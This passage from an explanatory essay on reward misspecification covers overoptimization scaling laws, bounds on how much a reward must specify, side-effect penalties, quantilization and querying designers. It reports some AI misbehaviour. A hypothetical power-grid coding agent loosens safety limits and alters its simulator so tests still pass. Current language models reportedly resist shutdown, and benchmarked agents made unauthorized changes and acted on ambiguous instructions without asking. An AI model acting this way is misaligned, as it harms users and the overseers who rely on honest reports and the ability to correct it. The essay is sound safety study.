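A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the packing robot can use only one new method at a time. A steadier grip adds 1 to speed and 0.5 to care. Throwing the boxes adds 1.2 to speed and takes 2 off care. Skipping the padding adds 1.6 to speed and takes 0.4 off care. The engineer values speed and care equally, so the grip is always the best choice. Her reward is speed plus some weight times care:

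| Methods the robot has found | Weights on care that lead it to choose the grip |
|---|---|
| Grip | Any weight, including zero |
| Grip and throwing | More than 0.08 |
| Grip, throwing and skipping the padding | More than 0.67 |

When the robot knows only the grip, the engineer can leave care out of the reward without losing anything. Once the robot discovers throwing, the same omission turns a gain of 1.5 into a loss of 0.8. She would have seen no sign of this in the robot's earlier behaviour. Pan and colleagues have reported sudden changes in behaviour as agents became more capable.

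The example also shows that the tolerable error in the reward need not shrink smoothly as the optimizer gets stronger, or shrink at all. When the robot discovers that it can skip the padding, the range of acceptable weights narrows, but a reward with no weight on care now does less damage than before, because skipping the padding is faster than throwing and only 0.3 worse than the grip. If the robot next found a method that added 3 to speed and 1 to care, the engineer could leave care out again. A more capable optimizer can find more methods that trade one valued thing for another, but also more that improve both. The objection gives good reason to think that weak optimizers are often safe with incomplete rewards. It is plausible that stronger ones need ever more accurate rewards, but that depends on which methods exist.

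Replies both support and dispute the objection. One supports it with much the same complaint that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reviewers made, that the model's assumptions make tradeoffs unavoidable. If so, the theorem formalizes an intuition more than it describes how proxies fail in practice.

An opposing argument is that an optimizer needs only one region of high-scoring states. It doesn't have to push the omitted variables to their worst values or separate them all from each other. It will move to whichever part of that region is easiest to reach and stay in, and that part will be good for people only by luck unless something else ties it to their interests. Correlations between variables therefore protect people only where the optimizer has no reason to leave familiar states.

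A third reply is about the burden of proof. If systems learn rewards from people, the error in the reward may fall, but the tolerable error may fall too. According to this reply, there are more ways for the error to exceed the tolerable level than to stay within it, so anyone who expects it to stay within that level has to explain why. This argument is weak as it stands, because counting the ways something could happen does not give their probabilities, and the same advances in learning may lower both the error and the tolerable level.

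Existing optimizers could provide some evidence. The market for air conditioners, for instance, optimizes for profit, customer ratings and professional reviews. If its products differ greatly from what buyers would want on reflection, even a modest optimizer can exploit the gap between those measures and people's real preferences. If they don't, the measures are good enough for an optimizer of that strength.

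### Where the curve turns

Karwowski and colleagues explained geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall in reinforcement learning. They used the occupancy measure, a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The attainable lists form a polytope, a region with flat faces, and any reward that depends on states and actions is a weighted sum of the entries. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarize the result by saying that the best policies for the proxy and for the true objective diverge once optimization pushes the occupancy measure to a face on which the two rewards disagree.

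Suppose the robot that moves boxes divides its time among waiting, the straight path at 400 boxes an hour and the detour at 360. The straight path also causes damage that the engineer would count as a loss of 100 boxes an hour, so it is worth only 300 to her. Her reward counts boxes but omits the damage. With three activities, the polytope is a triangle.

| | Waiting | Straight path | Detour | Proxy reward | True value |
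|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 253 | 220 |
| No waiting left | 0% | 53% | 47% | 381 | 328 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 400 | 300 |

The robot follows the steepest increase in its proxy reward. At first it cuts its waiting time and adds to both paths, more to the straight one. Both the proxy and the true objective rise because both are higher when the robot waits less. When there is no waiting left, the robot has reached an edge of the triangle, and it can increase the proxy further only by moving time from the detour to the straight path. Moving along that edge lowers the true value from 328 to 300.

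The waiting time serves the same role as the packing robot's spare budget, so the engineer can again predict when further optimization will start to do harm by tracking how much waiting time is left. An incomplete reward is most useful when the system it controls is badly run.

A reward that includes the damage but gives it too little weight would also make true value rise and then fall, so this pattern alone is not evidence that the designer left something out.

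### Measurements on learned scores

The best-known measurements of the curve come from a different kind of proxy, one that is learned rather than written by hand. To train a language model to give answers people like, developers often collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model takes the whole answer as its input, and its errors come from imperfect learning.

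Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimize against such a score. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Then they optimized against the proxies, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

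The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how fast the score improves at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Both values depend on the reward model. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there, as the paper acknowledges.

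If the formulas hold, they give the point where further optimization starts to lower the gold score. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. In this setting, stopping slightly past the peak loses little of the gain. If best-of-n peaked at 1,000 tries, undoing the whole gain would take some 50 billion tries.

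That last figure extrapolates far beyond any data, but the formula for best-of-n passed one test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 tries (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 tries (about 10 nats).

They also varied the models and the data:

- Larger reward models allowed higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size, so one could predict the peak for a size not yet tested.
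- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. More data helped after that. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one, while four times as much data helped substantially.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

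The last result, that a model five times larger did not overoptimize any sooner, bears on the claim that stronger systems need more accurate rewards. But the comparison covers only two sizes of GPT-3-family models, which are now several generations old, and the larger model may not have been much better at finding flaws in the score when both had the same limited room to search.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n did to get the same improvement, and the two looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. They point out that a model can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, which increases the divergence for no gain, while a small, well-aimed change can make a large difference. A threshold in nats from one training method is therefore little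 use for another. (They also found that penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping earlier.)

#### Why random error is not enough

Gao and colleagues show that noise in the proxy isn't enough to make the gold score fall, even though strong optimization selects for that noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real and half is noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never turns down. The same is approximately true if the noise is small and bounded. Since their gold scores did turn down, the errors must have been of some other kind, such as ones that grow worse on the unusual answers that strong optimization finds.

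#### Later measurements

Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization occurs there too, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits it well when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in the square root of the divergence did about as well as the formula. The rise and fall therefore looks like a general feature, but the choice of formula is less certain. Models with less capacity also relied more on simple features such as answer length.

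Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve, and Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, a proxy learned from M comparisons supports a gain in true reward of at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The two parts of the minimum have separate explanations. Staying within K nats of the original behaviour limits the gain much as choosing among about eᴷ random answers would. And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can help only in choosing among those.

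Because of the logarithm, extra data helps slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The developer can also use the logarithm to decide how far to optimize, since K should grow roughly as log(pM) and allowing much more risks overoptimization.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tried up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score along the curve. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Their tests could not distinguish √(log M) from log M for that proxy, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence that peak reward grows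 very slowly with data is therefore strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker and comes mostly from the larger proxies.

Their theory explains why true reward levels off better than it explains why true reward falls. In the proof that the bound is nearly achievable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy harder never lowers expected true reward, but after some point it stops helping. Optimizing a real reward model can lower true reward because the model is less accurate than this estimate, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues concluded about noise.

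#### Two kinds of curve

The packing robot and the box-moving robot show the effect of omitting a variable. The curves from Gao and colleagues, the work on direct methods, and Aouad and colleagues show errors in a learned score. The two problems look alike, but using one to predict the other can be misleading.

Optimizing a learned score favors answers that the score rates too highly, and more comparisons can correct this, even if slowly. When the score omits a variable, it can still be perfectly accurate about everything it covers, so more data about those things will not reveal what is missing.

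These experiments also could not have detected damage to a quality that people value but that both the gold model and the proxy leave out. Optimization could destroy such a quality while the gold score kept rising. The measured fall in gold score therefore reflects only the qualities that the gold model, the stand-in for human judgment, scores.

A smooth curve is also easier to extrapolate than one with a kink. Gao and colleagues could predict results at 10 nats from results at 6 because overoptimization had already affected the earlier data, whereas the efficient packing robot's level of care shows no sign of the decline before it begins.

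### How much a reward has to specify

The opposite approach is to assume a very capable optimizer and ask how good the reward must be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does this for consequentialist rewards, meaning rewards that depend only on outcomes. A reward for imitating a person, by contrast, depends on the actions themselves. The agent in the paper knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The model has no list of variables, so it applies whether the proxy is wrong because of omitted variables, wrong weights or learning errors.

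One measure of a reward is how many bits of information it carries about the true objective. If the designer conveys what she wants in a k-bit message, the reward can carry at most k bits.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between two values. The contemporary value is the best expected result of an agent that acts without any information. A robot running an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best average result of a very capable agent that maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want. This agent is far more dangerous because it may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, and Marklund and colleagues take the primordial value to be close to zero.

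Their Theorem 1 gives the number of bits a reward must carry if the agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, v),

where D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). V† is the threshold, and v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result behind it. The number p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent which aimed for that outcome would get it.

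We divide by p because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If she names one safe outcome and it turns out to be unattainable, the agent pursues whatever the reward ranks next. So she needs a list of safe outcomes long enough that at least one is likely to be attainable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

The theorem also requires that each outcome's value be independent of every other outcome's value, and that knowing which outcomes are attainable give no information about which are good.

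If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The bound then requires a reward of at least 2.3 million bits (about 290 kilobytes) if p is one in a million, and about 290 megabytes if p is one in a billion. Both sizes are feasible. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they suppose that specifying a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the reward might need to list millions or billions of such outcomes. A figure that large requires safe outcomes to be extraordinarily rare among all possible ones. The conclusion depends on whether they are that rare, and the paper offers illustrations of this rather than estimates.

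Marklund and colleagues recognize that the independence of outcomes is the least realistic condition. Someone who dislikes a broken vase by the window will also dislike one by the door. Their Theorem 2 therefore groups outcomes into cells, within which everything has the same value, and replaces p with the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that this need not raise p much, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or all unattainable together. But if a cell were as broad as "nothing in the building gets damaged", a capable robot could achieve it in nearly any building, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to a few bits. The argument is strongest where good outcomes have no such simple description.

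The other condition is also open to doubt. People have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so many of the outcomes that are easy to reach from the present state are acceptable to them. Shah and colleagues relied on this when they inferred from an intact vase that someone wanted it intact.

A set of M comparisons carries at most M bits, so the bound applies to learned scores too. With the same values of V† and v, 300,000 comparisons would be too few if no outcome could be attained more than about once in 129,000 attempts. However, a reward model that started from a language model also contains information about what people want, learned from a great deal of human writing, and that counts towards the total.

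#### Why some optimization still helps

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor reward can be useful to a limited agent, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the agent by subtracting from its objective the KL divergence between its behaviour and a harmless starting mixture of policies. A number λ sets the proxy reward's weight against this penalty, so a higher λ means stronger optimization. However few bits the designer can convey, some reward with that little information lets the agent do better than the contemporary value at some λ above zero. The only condition is that some policies in the starting mixture are at least sometimes better than others.

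The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus random noise, where η may be tiny. At λ = 0, the rate at which expected true value improves as λ increases is

η × the average variance of true value across the starting policies.

This is positive, so a little optimization helps. At first, the agent is only choosing among ordinary policies, and even a faint signal makes it choose the better ones slightly more often. As λ grows, the agent moves towards the highest-scoring policy, and the signal is too faint to ensure that this policy is safe. The early gain is also tiny because η is tiny, and the theorem gives no way to calculate the best λ for a real system.

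Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. An incompetent agent would do little harm, since it would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety limits that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The reward omits the danger those limits prevent, so the engineers would see fewer outages until a blackout occurred.

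Like Amodei and colleagues, Marklund and colleagues think the difficulty is the number of possible failures, not patching any one of them. Marklund and colleagues also note that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research were benign. Their theorems are about an agent that explicitly maximizes a fixed reward in an environment it understands. Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning for a limited time and then deploy them without further learning, and the theorems leave open when such a system is safe.

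## Choosing a safeguard: what each one changes

The argument from omission needs all four of its links (silence, a designer who cares, movement and harm), so an engineer who thinks her reward is risky has to break only one. Safeguards differ in which link they break, and therefore in what she has to know to use them.

### Adding the missing variable

The most direct safeguard is to add omitted attributes to the reward. If the ranking system's designers also reward diversity, the final true value rises from 14.1 to 17.3. Users who started at (2, 2, 6, 6), a state worth 16, then gain 1.3 points instead of losing 1.9. Well-being still ends at zero, because Theorem 1 applies to any attribute left out of the reward.

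Adding a term to the reward can also lead a strong optimizer to do something worse. Suppose the box-moving robot has a third route, which takes 9.5 seconds and runs over a trailing power cable. When the reward ignored the vase, the robot took the nine-second path through it and never touched the cable. Once a large penalty protects the vase, the cable route is the best one left, at 379 boxes an hour against 360 for the detour. If the cable powers a freezer full of medicine, the engineer would prefer a broken vase to a damaged cable.

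This safeguard is therefore best for a robot with few ways to save time, where she can find the omissions one by one in tests. It does little about omissions she has not thought of.

### Holding the unmentioned variables still

The engineer could instead leave some variables out of the reward and stop the robot from changing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze an ideal version of this in their Proposition 2. The robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and its reward is the true objective with those attributes fixed at those values. In every state the robot can then reach, the reward equals the true value, so any gain in reward is also a gain in true value.

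The packing robot that starts at speed 2 and care 2 would stop at speed 4, with a value of 6, instead of continuing to speed 4.25 and no care. From (2, 2, 6, 6), the ranking system would end with a value of 19.5, close to the best possible 20. These results depend on the starting state, because an attribute that starts too low stays too low. They also assume that the rewarded attributes have the correct weights. If the designers gave revenue ten times the weight of engagement, the same restricted system would end at 17.8.

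A real robot cannot keep everything constant (its tyres wear down, for example), and nobody can list every attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect robust versions of this safeguard to remain hard to build. Researchers have therefore tried to penalize change in general, without naming what should stay the same.

#### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

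r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs, and a large enough task reward will outweigh the penalty for doing so, while the second or two it saves by walking through a vase will not.

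Their measure of deviation is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

|S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never reach x. In the discounted version, it shrinks as the number of steps needed grows. The penalty is the average loss of access to states, compared with the baseline.

A simpler measure, which measures only whether the agent can still return to the baseline, failed in a small grid world where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Every push was irreversible, so pushing the box into a corner incurred the same penalty as pushing it to the side, and the agent took the shorter route and cornered the box. Relative reachability penalized cornering the box more, because that puts more states out of reach, and the agent took the longer route.

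However, the measure responds only weakly to the amount of damage. Suppose a robot can break vases but not mend them. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach the half of all states in which that vase is whole, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. Breaking a hundred gives a penalty just under 1, only about twice as much. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could reduce this problem, but someone would have to supply the weights.

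The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

- **The starting state.** In a restaurant world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent's task is to reach a goal square and has nothing to do with the sushi. With this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because eaten sushi is an irreversible change. They call this interference.
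- **The state if the agent had never acted.** In another world, a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. They call this offsetting.
- **The state if the agent had done nothing on its latest step.** Here the agent pays for each change once, when it makes it, and neither failure occurred.

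The third baseline, stepwise inaction, needs a correction for delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt does no immediate damage. When the vase breaks two steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the baseline misses the damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent stopped acting now, and compare it with what would have happened if the agent had stopped one step earlier.

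Doing nothing is not always a safe point of comparison. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash and any coffee in it will spill, so an agent that spills coffee in the car gets no penalty.

The experiments also favored the penalties. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that scored best on a performance measure encoding what the designer really wanted, which an engineer with an incomplete reward doesn't have.

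#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalize changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N, which may be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total of Rᵢ that the agent could get after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward is

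R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The penalty divides how much the action changes what the agent could achieve, compared with waiting, by how much it could achieve by waiting. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking equipment makes many goals harder to reach, including the one the designer failed to write down, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue that one too.

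Turner and colleagues tested this in five grid worlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards by default. The version that could plan ahead passed all five tests. It kept a box out of the corner, avoided bumping into a person, left its own off-switch alone, rescued a vase without putting it back on the belt, and did not block a pallet on its way to someone. Relative reachability with the never-acted baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their method's baseline and to its counting gains in ability as well as losses, and they expect relative reachability to pass too if it made both changes.

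These penalties count gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. But the robot that sweeps dust from its path may also become better at many things, and the penalty would then apply to a change that its owner likes.

Too large a penalty stops the agent from doing its task. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished, because reaching the goal square ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable. The penalty fraction was then 1, so finishing was worth 1 − λ, which is negative. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that early versions err towards inaction.

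#### SafeLife

Larger tests used SafeLife, a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of live cells grow, move and die by fixed rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced it, called side effects "a large and unsolved problem" and suggested that both penalties needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation there. The task reward covered the grey cells the agent built or the red cells it removed, but not green cells. The method needed only one auxiliary reward, the output of a neural network trained to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into a single number. The results below compare the penalized agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

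| Task | Damage to green patterns, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build, static world with few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells, static world | About 75% | About the same |
| Build, static world with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build, world where new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

The attainable utility preservation penalty reduced damage on every task, but only by a quarter when the task was removing cells. Agents trained with a cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state did less damage on two of the static tasks, but usually earned no reward in the changing world. Raising the penalty weight λ far enough again made the agent stop moving. Turner and colleagues tested each agent in the worlds it had trained in, so the results don't show how well attainable utility preservation works in new ones.

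These penalties protect omitted variables whose loss is permanent. They do much less for the ranking system, which can easily switch from repetitive content back to varied content. Undiscounted relative reachability does not penalize reversible changes at all, and attainable utility preservation penalizes easily reversible actions only lightly. Diversity could therefore stay near zero for years with little or no penalty, as long as the users didn't leave for good.

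#### Language-model agents

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the second penalty to language-model agents, replacing its auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers. They report far fewer ethical violations in text-based games, with little loss of reward.

Another approach is to list the changes an agent may make and count any other change as damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark specifies which records the agent may change and how, and a program checks the agent's successful changes against that list.

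Eleven models of the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation did each task once, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorized change. Among successful runs on tasks with a clear instruction, the rate was 4.1%. For example, an agent might reply to a customer about an outage, as instructed, but also comment on a linked internal ticket. Unauthorized changes were about twice as common when the target belonged to a thread or series or had related records in another tool (21% to 22%) as when it stood alone or had outside recipients (9% to 11%).

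That pattern fits the idea that links between variables spread damage, but many of the extra changes didn't help with the task. For example, commenting on the ticket doesn't speed up writing the customer's reply. The budget argument therefore explains these side effects poorly, and an agent may instead have learned that such comments are usually welcome.

### Revising the reward as the state changes

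A change in an unmentioned variable does no harm if what the optimizer gains is worth more than what it gives up. An incomplete reward can give good results for a while, so the engineer might replace it before the results turn bad.

This works only if her robot meets some minimum standard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 3 covers a robot that may do anything that raises its reward. Such a robot could add a tiny amount ε to a rewarded attribute while subtracting 1/ε from an unmentioned one. If ε is small enough, people are worse off after any length of time, however short. The largest gain she can guarantee is therefore zero, which she gets by switching the robot off immediately.

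Theorem 3 assumes an efficient robot, one that wastes nothing, and ranks the attributes by sensitivity, the extra true value per unit of extra budget. If the reward can cover J attributes, the designer should choose the J with the highest sensitivities and value them as the true objective does. Within some region around the current state, every increase in reward then also increases true value, because each unit of budget the robot takes from an unmentioned attribute was producing less value there than it will in a rewarded one.

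In the ranking system, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s), so the lowest attributes matter most. When revenue and engagement are at 2 and diversity and well-being are at 6, the first two have a sensitivity of 0.25 and the others 0.08, so rewarding only revenue and engagement is the right choice. When all four are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1 and the guarantee no longer holds. When revenue and engagement are at 7 and diversity and well-being are at 1, the same reward moves budget from attributes with a sensitivity of 0.5 to ones with 0.07.

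The designers must check often enough to switch before the robot can leave the safe region (Proposition 4), so a faster robot needs more frequent checks. The guarantee can also end long before the best state. From (1, 1, 3, 3), it holds only until all four attributes reach 3, a state worth 12 that leaves 64 of the 100 budget units unused.

Proposition 5 reaches the best state by combining revision with holding still. In each round, the designers reward only the most and least sensitive attributes, in the correct proportion, while the others stay fixed. If each round runs to completion, the ranking system gets there in four:

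| Rewarded pair | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth replies that designers use a proxy because they lack the measurements this requires. Two of the four rounds reward well-being, which the designers left out because they could hardly measure it. They must also know every attribute's sensitivity in every state, which amounts to measuring true value, and must hold constant things they may be unable to observe. If they can do all this, Neth sees little reason to use a proxy.

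The disagreement is about why the reward is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell limit how many attributes the reward can include at once, but any attribute can be included at some point. Neth considers attributes that can never be included. Both situations occur. A company may be able to measure diversity but not want to pay to measure it on every post, while nobody may have a measure of community well-being that can guide the ranking of individual posts. An occasional survey of users could still indicate that well-being has fallen too low, so the designers would know when to stop optimizing, but not what to reward next.

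### Limiting the optimization

Neth considers that weaker policy, which he calls "chill optimization". The designer builds the best proxy she can and lets the system optimize it while she watches whether things are getting better or worse overall. If they get worse, she stops the system, tries to build a better proxy and starts again. She doesn't need to know how much true value there is or what causes it. Neth notes that Karwowski and colleagues suggest a similar early-stopping strategy for reinforcement learning.

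The policy doesn't guarantee a gain, because true value may fall from the beginning. Any gain also depends on how soon the damage becomes visible. Suppose the packing robot's speed rises by 0.05 a week and passes 4, where true value peaks at 6. If complaints about damaged goods take two weeks to arrive, the engineer stops it at speed 4.1, when true value has fallen to 5.61. If they take four weeks, she stops it at 4.2, when true value has fallen to 4.90.

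Neth adds that true value can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and that optimization might be helping when it does. The system must also let people switch it off. He mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

The designer can instead limit how hard the system searches. Krakovna and colleagues mention quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than taking the best one. It samples from a base distribution, such as the actions people ordinarily take, so actions within the top fraction keep their relative probabilities.

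A quantilizer limits the risk of disaster regardless of what the reward omits, because restricting the choice to a fraction q of ordinary actions multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If one in 10,000 ordinary actions is a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 10% causes one with probability at most 1 in 1,000, even if the disaster has the highest reward and a maximizer would therefore always choose it.

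For the packing robot, let the base distribution be an even draw from all the settings within its budget:

| Fraction q | Average speed | Average care | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.91 | 1.91 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 3.82 | 1.22 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 4.15 | 0.58 | 4.7 |
| Best setting only | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Care still falls, but it stays well above zero at q = 10%. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is log(1/q) nats, which is 2.3 at q = 10% and 4.6 at q = 1%.

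The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If people ordinarily neglect the omitted variable, so will the quantilizer. The bound also weakens quickly over successive choices. An agent that quantilizes ten steps separately, at q = 10%, can make a given sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the designer would have to apply the method to whole plans. Some tasks also need rare actions. If only one plan in a million works, q has to be around one in a million for the agent to succeed reliably, and a disaster could become a million times more likely.

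### Asking about the variables a plan would change

Asking the designer can settle whether she cares about a variable that her reward omits. Nobody could ask about every omitted variable, but a planner can shorten the list to those that a good plan would change.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh (2018). The method represents the world as a list of features, some of which the agent may change freely. The agent uses minimax regret to choose which of the other features to ask the supervisor about, meaning that it picks the question that leaves the smallest worst-case gap between the plan it ends up with and the best plan the supervisor would have allowed.

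Suppose the robot may ask one question and must not change anything without permission. One of its three routes, the detour, harms nothing.

| Question | If yes | If no | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I break the vase? | 400 boxes | 360 boxes, though 379 might have been allowed | 19 |
| May I run over the cable? | 379 boxes, though 400 might have been allowed | 360 boxes, though 400 might have been allowed | 40 |

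The agent should ask about the vase. It has no reason to ask about the colour of the ceiling, which no plan would change, or about a porcelain figure in a far corner. It can ask about the vase only if its list of features includes the vase, and Krakovna and colleagues say this reliance on features keeps the method from being general.

Mindermann and colleagues instead have the program show the designer a few candidate reward functions, and she chooses the one whose behaviour she likes best. Alice's flight program had learned that she dislikes stops, but not what she thinks of red-eyes. It can offer her two rewards that both ignore stops. One would make it buy a $6 red-eye and the other an $8 daytime flight. She would never have written either reward, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she minds overnight legs.

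After each answer, the program updates its beliefs by inverse reward design, then picks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. This is a question that Alice can answer with confidence but whose answer the program can't predict. If Alice were unsure, her answer would be mostly noise. In tests with simulated designers, asking a few small questions led to better choices in new environments than asking for a single choice from all the possible rewards. Questions that the program selected did better than random ones.

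Mindermann and colleagues did not test their method with real designers, who may find it hard to compare two bad options. Like inverse reward design, the method also misses features that are absent from the training environment. Asking about plans in the building where the robot will work avoids this problem, provided the robot asks before it acts.

Language-model agents often act on ambiguous instructions without asking what the user meant. In 45 of the office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the instruction was ambiguous, as when a user asks the agent to forward an email and two messages fit the description. The models had explicit instructions to ask in such cases, but they changed something without asking in 38.8% of these runs, with rates from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 76% when the ambiguity lay inside a thread or a recurring series. *Small agents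 should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained variants of a small model learned to ask on new tasks with an ambiguous contact, and concludes that training needs examples of asking, not only of mistakes.

| Safeguard | Link it breaks | Information it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the missing variable | The reward is silent | Which variable is missing, and its weight | The optimizer moves another omitted variable |
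| Hold unmentioned variables still | Optimization moves the variable | A baseline, a measure of change and the size of the penalty | The agent blocks harmless change, stops working or neglects things reversibly |
| Revise the reward | The movement does harm | Which variables matter most now, and a way to measure them | An important variable can never be measured |
| Stop early | Optimization moves the variable far | Whether true value is rising or falling | The damage becomes visible too late |
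| Quantilize | Optimization moves the variable far | A base distribution of acceptable actions | The task needs an action that is too rare |
| Ask the designer | Silence hides what she cares about | Which variables a plan would change | The agent does not ask, or has no feature for the variable |

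## Deciding after a failure whether omission caused it

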